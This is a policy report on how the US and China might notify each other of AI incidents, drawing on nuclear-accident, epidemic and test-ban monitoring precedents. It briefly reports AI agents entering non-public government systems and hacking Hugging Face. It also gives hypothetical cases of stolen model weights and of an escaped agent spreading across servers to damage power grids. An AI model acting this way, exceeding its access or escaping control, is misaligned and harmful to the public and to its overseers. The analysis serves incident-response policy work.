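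It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent did not mention one in his remarks on the summit. IANS had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting, in which case it took place on time. Either way, the results officials described concern military decisions and unspecified guardrails, and include no rule for sending or answering an alert.

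The talks have at least survived some friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, nonetheless describes a warm meeting. But chip rules are a familiar dispute, both leaders wanted a successful summit, and nobody had died, unlike in 1999 and 2001.

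### What the governments have not defined

Four things that an official would need to know before using the channel are missing from the public record:

- **Which incidents count.** In September, Bessent referred to incidents that could threaten national security, and in November to serious ones. Recent cases show how much room this leaves. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither government has said whether it would expect a notice if something similar happened to a Chinese agency or company.
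- **Who staffs it.** The Treasury has led the talks for the United States. On the Chinese side, the commerce ministry reported the first dialogue and the foreign ministry answers questions about the channel. None of the three is an obvious home for a technical watch team.
- **How quickly a reply is due.** Bessent wants prompt warnings. Neither side has given a deadline for sending a warning or for acknowledging one.
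- **What happens after an alert.** The recipient might have to investigate, help, or do nothing. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published the morning after the agreement, pointed to the first gap and to uncertainty about what each side would tell the other.

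The Moscow hotline also began with few rules, and it worked. But its purpose was to let two leaders write whatever they wanted, and they could judge for themselves when a war in the Middle East was serious enough to use it. An incident channel has to work for officials at a lower level. A duty officer who receives an odd report at night needs a written standard for deciding whether to tell a rival government, and without one will probably wait for instructions.

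Companies are not involved either. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement was a key gap. American companies run the most capable American models, so their engineers would probably notice an incident well before any official did.

### Two designs for a channel

Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks. He wanted it to cover both military and civilian systems. In his military example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military wants to tell the Chinese military quickly that the drone's behavior is unintended. In his civilian example, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is buying up assets on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure,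 and the two governments might have only minutes to act together.

Under Ruhl's plan, the two governments could build a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents over the lines they already had. He modeled it on a 1971 American–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, in which the two sides agreed to warn each other of certain accidents and some missile launches. An AI version could include notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. He chose this approach because it avoids the most sensitive disputes, such as export controls on chips, and because people on both sides, including Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had already spoken well of similar measures.

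Part of that plan has become harder because Trump revoked an executive order in January 2025. Ruhl had compared notices of training runs to the reports that American companies owed their government under that order. Reusing the existing lines would also carry over the 48-hour rule and the habit of not answering. Ruhl knew about this habit and saw it as a reason to work harder on crisis communication, since a hotline helps only if both sides use it.

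The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would be separate from the existing lines, which they consider too slow, too political, and short of staff who understand AI. Duty officers would use it to send facts about incidents. Most of their other choices are meant to keep it out of politics:

- It would have only two members, because the United States and China lead in AI and more parties would bring more agendas.
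- It would be voluntary and create no enforceable duties, so that neither side gains an advantage by joining. They even prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like regulation.
- It would cover dangers that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, and theft by third parties. Attacks that one government blames on the other would go elsewhere, because an argument over blame could shut the channel down.
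- Civilian agencies would run it, because military contacts are usually the first to suffer when relations worsen.

The State Department might lead for the United States, as it does at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI companies. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh say that the regulator could also lead, because the foreign ministry lacks technical experts.

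The proposal sets out three tiers that determine when officials use the channel and how it operates. The tiers draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. An event counts as an incident only if an AI system endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes slowly developing harms. The intrusion into Australian health statistics would probably not have qualified.

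Godek and Elmgren's proposal is broader. They want a standing dialogue with four functions:

1. agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

The order makes sense, because officials can hardly notify each other of incidents they have not defined. Subgroups would bring together technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, which would partly answer Harjani's objection. Other subgroups would be military, and the older defence channels would handle physical accidents involving military AI, such as the one involving Ruhl's drone.

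These designs differ mainly in the role they give the military. A purely civilian channel is more likely to stay open after a political shock. But the incidents most likely to start a war involve armed forces, and messages about them would have to go over the lines that failed in 2001 and 2022. Keeping the civilian and military channels separate seems right for a first version, provided that the civilian officers know whom to call when a message turns out to concern a military system. The September agreement leaves room for this, since it pairs the AI channel with a military memorandum.

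Voluntary use is harder to assess. A binding duty to use the channel would probably have prevented any agreement, and neither government could enforce one. However, a voluntary channel lets officials stay silent about embarrassing incidents, which are the ones the other side most needs to hear about. Elmgren and Koh would still start now, even though neither government yet has good systems for learning about domestic incidents.

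### An invented example: stolen weights

The following made-up example assumes a channel much like the one Elmgren and Koh describe, with officers on duty at both ends. Times are Washington time, twelve hours behind Beijing.

1. *Monday, 6 a.m.* Engineers at an American AI company discover that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. Three hours later, the company tells CAISI.
2. *Monday, 1 p.m.* CAISI, which tested the model before its release, confirms that it can break into hospital and power-grid systems. Investigators suspect a criminal group that extorts money by locking its victims' computers, and they see no sign of a government behind it. The case therefore counts as theft by a third party and falls within the channel's scope.
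3. *Monday, 3 p.m.* The State Department's duty officer sends a notice on an agreed form. It describes the theft, the kind of damage the model could do, and what American agencies are doing about it. It includes a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, a short code that lets an investigator recognise an exact copy without having the original. The notice leaves out how the model works and how the thieves got in.
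4. *Monday, 3.20 p.m.* It is the middle of the night in Beijing. The foreign ministry's duty officer acknowledges the notice and wakes an engineer at the Cyberspace Administration.
5. *Monday, 9 p.m.* The Chinese side asks whether the company can switch off the stolen copy. The Americans reply that it cannot, and send general advice on which systems to protect first.
6. *Wednesday, 8 a.m.* Computers fail at hospitals in two Chinese cities. Investigators trace the attack to a rented server, find a copy of the weights there and match it to the fingerprint. Beijing asks whether the United States had any part in the attack, and Washington denies it. The two sides exchange server addresses, and each shuts down the machines on its own territory.
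7. *A month later.* Technical officials from both countries meet to review the case, and add a field to the form that they wished they had had.

A call over the defence line, requested when the notice went out, would have taken place at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, seven hours after the hospitals failed. By then, Chinese investigators would have found an American model attacking Chinese hospitals, and Washington would not yet have told China about a theft. The notice gives Chinese officials a second explanation to test and evidence they can check. It does not prove that the United States is innocent, since a government planning an attack could send such a notice as cover.

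The hardest decision, at 3 p.m. on Monday, is whether to tell Beijing about the theft. Doing so would reveal that a valuable American model is now outside the company's defences, and Chinese intelligence might try to get a copy. Some American officials would want to wait until they had recovered the weights. The fingerprint helps a little because it reveals nothing about the model's contents, but it no longer matches if the thieves change even one number in the file.

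The design also depends on knowing who the thief is. If investigators had suspected Chinese intelligence on Monday, the case would have fallen outside the channel's scope, and the notice might never have gone out. Investigators often need weeks to identify a hacker, so the two governments would have to decide in advance whether an officer may send a notice while the culprit is still unknown. If not, the channel would go unused in many of the thefts it was designed for.

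## Duties to notify other states, from Chernobyl to AI incidents

The new channel between Washington and Beijing does not require either government to report anything. Most states have accepted binding duties to report nuclear accidents and epidemics, after governments kept quiet about disasters that then spread across borders. Both duties have since been tested in real emergencies. Laws on AI incidents are newer and mostly require companies to report to regulators.

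### Sixty-eight hours of silence

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986. Officials in Moscow heard of an accident before dawn, but the plant's managers told them that the reactor was intact. A government commission reached the neighbouring town of Pripyat at about 8 p.m. and decided overnight to evacuate it. Buses began evacuating nearly 50,000 people at 2 p.m. on Sunday, more than 36 hours after the explosion, and the Soviet government had still not told any other country about the accident.

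At about 7 a.m. on Monday (9 a.m. in Moscow), a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. Forsmark's managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent hundreds of people home. Then other Swedish sites reported similar readings, and the wind direction suggested that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked several Soviet agencies what had happened, but the agencies said they had no information. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting that there had been an accident and that a reactor was damaged. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak about the accident in public until 14 May.

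The delay slowed Poland's response. Its monitoring stations picked up the cloud early on Monday, but its scientists had to guess at the cause. Zbigniew Jaworowski, who advised the Polish government, recalled learning about Chernobyl from the BBC that evening. Poland began handing out iodine on Tuesday and reached about 18 million people within days. But iodine protects the thyroid best if people take it before they are exposed or within a few hours afterwards, and a call from Moscow on Saturday would have made that possible.

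### The convention of 1986

The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Government experts had drafted it in about four weeks that summer. They could start from voluntary guidelines on the same subject, which the IAEA had published in January 1985.

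The core of the convention is short:

- **Who reports.** A state must report an accident at a facility or in an activity under its control if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety.
- **To whom.** The report goes to the IAEA and to the states that the accident may affect. The IAEA passes it on to others.
- **What.** The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later ones cover the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures.
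- **How soon.** The word in the text is "forthwith". There is no deadline in hours.

Each state also names a contact point that the IAEA can reach day and night.

The reporting state decides for itself whether a release could matter to its neighbours, and the convention sets no radioactivity threshold. The IAEA cannot send inspectors to check. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. A state that fails to report faces no penalty beyond a possible legal dispute, and states could opt out of the dispute procedure when they joined.

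### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down over the following days. Japan was in contact with the IAEA the same day, so the basic duty to notify worked, but the information it provided was less satisfactory. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's head, flew to Tokyo a week into the accident to ask for faster and fuller reports. Japan first rated the accident at 4 on the seven-point international scale and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the tsunami. In April the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning.

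Much of this was ignorance rather than concealment. The operators had lost their instruments and did not know the state of their reactors. An AI company that has lost control of a system might also not know what state it is in during the first hours.

In 2017 no state reported a radioactive release that spread across Europe. Monitoring stations detected ruthenium-106, which forms in nuclear fuel, in late September and early October. When the IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source on their territory, none said they did. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) later gathered more than a thousand measurements and traced the cloud to the southern Urals, most probably to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel. At a station near Mayak, Russia's weather service had recorded a level nearly a thousand times that of the previous month. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied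 any accident, and a Russian commission suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere.

The levels over Europe were harmless, so even if Russia had admitted a release, it could have argued that no other state's safety was at stake and the convention did not apply. Other countries still found out, as Sweden had in 1986, because radioactive dust drifts and physicists can tell from its composition what kind of plant it came from. Most AI incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, would leave nothing comparable for other countries to measure.

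### The 24-hour rule for epidemics

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which eventually killed 774 people, began spreading in southern China in November 2002. China first reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003. The delay of nearly three months broke no rule, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

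WHO's member states rewrote the regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. It replaced the list of three diseases with a test that works for unknown ones. Officials ask four questions:

1. Is the event's effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

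A state should assess an event within 48 hours of hearing about it. If the answer to at least two of the assessment questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, require notice regardless of the answers.

The revised rules also let WHO act on information from sources other than the government concerned, which the nuclear convention does not allow as clearly. If WHO sees a rumour or a news report, it can ask the government about it, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. WHO can warn other states if the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough.

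WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan through this second route. On 30 December 2019, the city's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notice leaked online. The next day the commission posted a statement on its website reporting 27 cases. WHO's office in China found the statement there, while WHO staff elsewhere picked up a post about the outbreak on ProMED, an e-mail service for disease specialists. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. Chinese officials answered on 3 January, about a day later than the rules allowed, with details of 44 cases. WHO alerted all its member states on 5 January.

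More serious delays followed. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official approval. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had split over whether it should.

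Whether China broke the rules in December is still open to dispute. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause seems both serious and unusual, so the answer to two of the four questions was yes by the last days of the month. But the deadline runs only from when the national authorities have made their assessment, and a local government that hesitates to report bad news upward can delay that assessment. An AI deadline that runs from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident has the same weakness.

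States also have a reason to hesitate before reporting an incident. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron coronavirus variant, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing the country for its openness. A government that reports an AI incident might similarly expect other countries to ban its companies' models.

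WHO's members amended the regulations again in June 2024. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. They kept the 24-hour deadline and added no penalty for missing it. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them in July and left WHO the following January.

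### What AI companies must report

The AI rules resemble the domestic half of the nuclear system, in which a plant reports to its own regulator. They differ widely in what counts as an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's separate rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, set similar deadlines.

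California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape oversight can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

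China has no comparable law for frontier models. Its national emergency plan routes AI security incidents through the ordinary chain of reports from local officials to the central government. The firm deadlines are in cybersecurity incident rules that took effect in November 2025. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a significant incident to its sector's regulator and the police. For the gravest incidents, that regulator has another half hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China. Other network operators have four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than the Western ones, but they apply to whoever runs the damaged network, who may not know that an AI system caused the damage.

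These reports would be easier to compare if they shared a format. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published one in February 2025. Its 29 items cover matters such as what happened, who was harmed and what the system was doing. The format is voluntary and sets no deadline for reporting, but anyone who uses it must complete seven of the items.

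The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closest to a promise that countries will alert each other. According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In the text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and promise to share alerts about serious incidents. President Macron had made this sharing one of three priorities, and Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported that he wanted it to be faster.

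The promise has no deadline. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The Call is also limited because the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

### One incident, seven clocks

A hypothetical case shows how these rules fit together. A Californian company that has signed both the European code and the Paris Call sells a frontier model in America and Europe. In early 2027, a copy working as an agent escapes the company's controls, spreads to rented servers and destroys equipment in the power grids of Poland and China. A hospital patient dies in each country. At 8 a.m. on Monday 1 March, California time, engineers confirm that their model is responsible and is still running. It is midnight in Beijing, where the grid operator has just discovered the damage.

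| Rule | Who tells whom | Latest time in California | Does the report cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cyber rules, first step | Grid operator tells its regulator and the police | Monday, 9 a.m. | No |
| China's cyber rules, second step | Regulator tells the Cyberspace Administration | Monday, 9:30 a.m. | No |
| California, danger to life | Company tells a public authority such as the police | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | No |
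| EU code of practice | Company tells the AI Office | Wednesday 3 March | Yes, to Brussels |
| New York | Company tells the state's AI office | Thursday 4 March | No |
| California, ordinary report | Company tells the Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March | No |
| Paris Call | Signers alert one another | None | Yes, among signers |

The central authorities in Beijing would know within ninety minutes that part of the grid had failed, but no rule in the table would require anyone to tell them why. The US government could explain over the new US–China channel but would not have to, and no federal agency appears in the table. California's emergency office is allowed, but not required, to pass reports on to the federal government.

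The only AI incident report that a US company must send abroad goes to the EU regulator in Brussels, and it is required because the company sells its model in Europe. This kind of cross-border notice is unusual because a private company informs a foreign regulator while its own government may not know about the incident. The report could arrive up to two days after the company understood what had happened. An agent that can copy itself between servers could do much more damage in that time, so the shortest European deadline is better suited to investigating an incident than to responding to an emergency.

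A longer deadline makes the report more likely to be right. To allow for this, other fields usually ask for a bare notice at once and details later, as the nuclear convention and China's cyber rules do. California's 24-hour rule is a step in this direction, though it applies only when lives are at risk.

### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

The first large test of who tells whom about an AI discovery came before most of these rules had been used much. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but wrote in their joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are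 designed to withstand quantum computers.

Every country uses much the same cryptography, so the news mattered everywhere. It spread in this order:

1. **The American government, from the summer.** VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two agencies about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, and the other was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration asked the companies to pause this work. It is unclear whether they all did.
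2. **Britain, on an unknown date before 3 December.** The National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
3. **The public, on 2 December.** The NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.
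4. **The public again, on 5 December.** The two companies confirmed their part, and the White House circulated their statement.

The public stages went badly. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the company had first shown that work to the American government and a group of outside cryptographers. The NSA's warning followed two days later without details, and many people could not tell whether it concerned the same result. On 3 December, Britain's agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the published attack. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and by Saturday an American official was giving assurances that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

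European governments were among those with little reliable information, yet their officials had to compare risks and calm the public. On 4 December the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, summarising a Politico report, wrote that EU countries feared the United States was not giving them full information.

That complaint raises doubts about the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed it on 9 November, alongside France, Finland and the Netherlands. By VandeHei's account, the companies' talks with the American government had begun months earlier. In their defence, a weakness that researchers find in a test is not obviously an "incident", and the companies may have told some signers in private. They were also consulting the American government on what to disclose and when, and a company in that position can keep a promise to foreign governments only as far as its own government permits.

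No law described above clearly required anyone to report the findings. Nobody was hurt, no system escaped, and the models did what the researchers had asked. The companies reported the findings anyway, which is a point in favor of voluntary reporting. They say they did so "promptly" but have withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how long it took.

### Was China told?

There is no public sign that Washington warned Beijing before 2 December, and the reporting suggests that it did not want to. VandeHei wrote that American intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. At the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing the day after the American warning, reporters asked about Nvidia's chips and a proposed ban on Chinese cars, but there is no question or answer about the findings in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular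 Press Conference on December 3, 2026*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the American announcement as news on 4 December, in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). China most probably learned of the weaknesses when everyone else did, but a secret notice would leave no public trace, so nobody outside the two governments can be sure.

The US–China channel might have covered the findings, since broken encryption would threaten national security. But the two governments had still not defined what counts as an incident, and the channel may not have been running.

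The case for telling China is that Chinese banks and hospitals depend on much the same algorithms as American ones, so a criminal who exploited the weaknesses could do damage in both countries. A Chinese laboratory might also find them independently, and then silence would have protected nothing. The case against is capability leakage, because a rival's mathematicians who learn only that a weakness exists will know that a search is worth the effort. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so each month of delay in China's search protects American secrets.

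The public warning was a compromise between the two. It told every country to move to the new standards but withheld the method. That is probably the best way to notify a rival of this kind of danger, and there was little reason to send Beijing a private version a day earlier. A similar warning would not work for the hypothetical power-grid attack, where hours matter and the remedy depends on details such as which servers the model has reached.

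China would probably have done the same. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their network products to the government within two days, and barred researchers from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether the rules cover a weakness in the underlying mathematics, but a Chinese laboratory that made the discovery first would have had strong reason to tell its own government and nobody abroad.

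## Seismic monitoring developed before the nuclear test ban

Seismologists worked on detecting underground nuclear tests for almost forty years before governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. These tests are harder to discover than the Chernobyl accident, which Sweden detected because radioactive dust drifted over its monitoring stations. Rock usually traps the radioactive material from an underground test, and a state that had promised not to test would try to hide it. The seismologists' work is perhaps the clearest case of verification research done long before an agreement needed it.

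### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the Earth. A monitoring network has to pick these waves out of the background noise from wind, sea and traffic, and seismologists then have to work out what caused them.

An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground first moves upward at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is upward at some stations and downward at others. Earthquakes also produce stronger surface waves relative to the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and many start deeper than anyone can drill. Background noise hides these differences when the event is small.

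For explosions in hard, old rock, such as that of the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, a common rule of thumb is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). A one-kiloton test therefore has a magnitude of about 4.5. A state can weaken the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock. A one-kiloton test hidden that well would look like an explosion of 14 tonnes, with a magnitude of about 3.1.

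A more sensitive seismic network detects smaller tests, but it also records many more earthquakes. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) reports figures agreed by American and British experts. Western stations could then detect events in the Soviet Union down to magnitude 4.75, or about 125 shallow events a year. A proposed international network would detect events down to magnitude 3.75, or about 1,000 a year, and someone would have to show that each was not a nuclear explosion.

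### From the 1958 conference to the partial ban

Scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to police a test ban. They had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the previous September. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the American Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

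The experts recommended 170 to 180 control posts around the world. They expected this network to identify 90 percent of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 20 to 100 unexplained events a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that each team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles. The experts did not make clear who would staff the posts.

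American tests in autumn 1958 produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and in January 1959 the White House announced that the conclusions on underground tests needed revision. Diplomats then argued for years over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. That summer the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

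Meanwhile, the American government had begun to fund better seismology through its Vela Uniform programme. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that the programme had spent about 450 million dollars by 1970. It paid for 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries, whose records also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

Single stations were not sensitive enough, so researchers built arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area. A computer shifts the sensors' recordings in time and adds them together, so a wave from one direction grows stronger while random noise partly cancels. Norway and the United States agreed in 1968 to build a very large array in southeastern Norway, and the research centre NORSAR developed around it.

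Two Soviet explosions in September 1979 show what the Norwegian array could detect. On 14 September, the Soviet Union set off a device of less than a kiloton a minute after a large earthquake in Kamchatka. The earthquake hid the explosion in the usual frequency band, but the explosion stood out at higher frequencies. Two days later, Soviet scientists set off a device of a third of a kiloton in a Ukrainian coal mine to clear it of gas. The array's computer detected the explosion, but an analyst left the faint signal out of the published bulletin. Ringdal and colleagues found the signal in the archive only after a Russian newspaper revealed the explosion in 1992.

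### The Group of Scientific Experts

After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a permanent group with a political mandate, and the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976. The group was to specify a worldwide network of stations, the communications between them, and the centres that would process their data, although no treaty negotiations depended on its work.

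The group presented its first design in March 1978. More than fifty stations would send a short summary of every signal, giving its arrival time, strength and frequency. They would send the full recording only if another country asked for it, partly because telex lines of the period carried just 80 bits a second and partly because the Soviet Union was wary of exchanging full recordings. The Soviet Union dropped most of its objections in July 1986.

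The experts then tested their designs three times, mostly on natural earthquakes:

| Test | Dates | Stations | Countries | Data centres | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October–December 1984 | 75 | 37 | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | Worldwide exchange of signal summaries |
| Second | April–June 1991 | 60 | 34 | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra, Arlington | Full recordings over fast links |
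| Third | January 1995–early 2000 | 133 by the end | 60 by the end | Arlington | Continuous operation of a whole prototype system |

The first test exposed differences in equipment and standards. The second test showed that the software was inadequate and convinced the experts that the final system should have one data centre, not four that had to merge their results. The third test used a new method of matching signals from different stations. The Arlington centre employed about 50 people and cost an estimated 30 million dollars a year, which the United States paid. Its software became the starting point for the treaty's data centre in Vienna.

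### Americans and Soviets at each other's test sites

A private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up the first American monitoring stations near a Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three stations near the test site in Kazakhstan and three near the one in Nevada. The Soviet Union had halted its tests the year before, while the Reagan administration continued testing and doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* that the council wanted to show that existing technology was good enough to verify one. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that the first station was running by 9 July.

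The first station was working six weeks after the agreement was signed, which is very fast, but the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to help. The Communist Party approved the project and told its propaganda department to publicise it. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

The United States and the Soviet Union began measuring each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 because of a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified the treaty, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, since Soviet explosions looked too large on seismographs. They looked that large partly because the old rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits an explosion's energy well, whereas the younger rock under the Nevada site absorbs much of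 it.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side set off one explosion at its own site while the other measured it there. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans used a cable buried near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The two yields were similar, but a Norwegian array measured magnitudes of 5.1 and 6.9, a sixtyfold difference in the strength of the waves.

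NORSAR's seismologists had already found a way around this by measuring a slower type of wave that local rock affects less. Their estimate for the Kazakh explosion was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Diplomats had argued over the accusation of cheating for more than a decade, and Ringdal and colleagues write that the quarrel over yields ended after this joint measurement. The experiment also helped the two governments agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty, which came into force in 1990.

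### The treaty and its network

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994. They ended in August 1996 without the unanimous agreement that the conference's rules required (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, and the rest detect sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or radioactive material in the air. By July 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and working, according to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the network from Vienna. All member states receive the data and decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

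The treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 named countries that must ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

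The network has nonetheless detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably smaller than a kiloton. Its record on very small explosions is weaker. Seismologists found no sign of the two sub-kiloton devices that India said it set off on 13 May 1998, though the explosions may have been smaller than India claimed.

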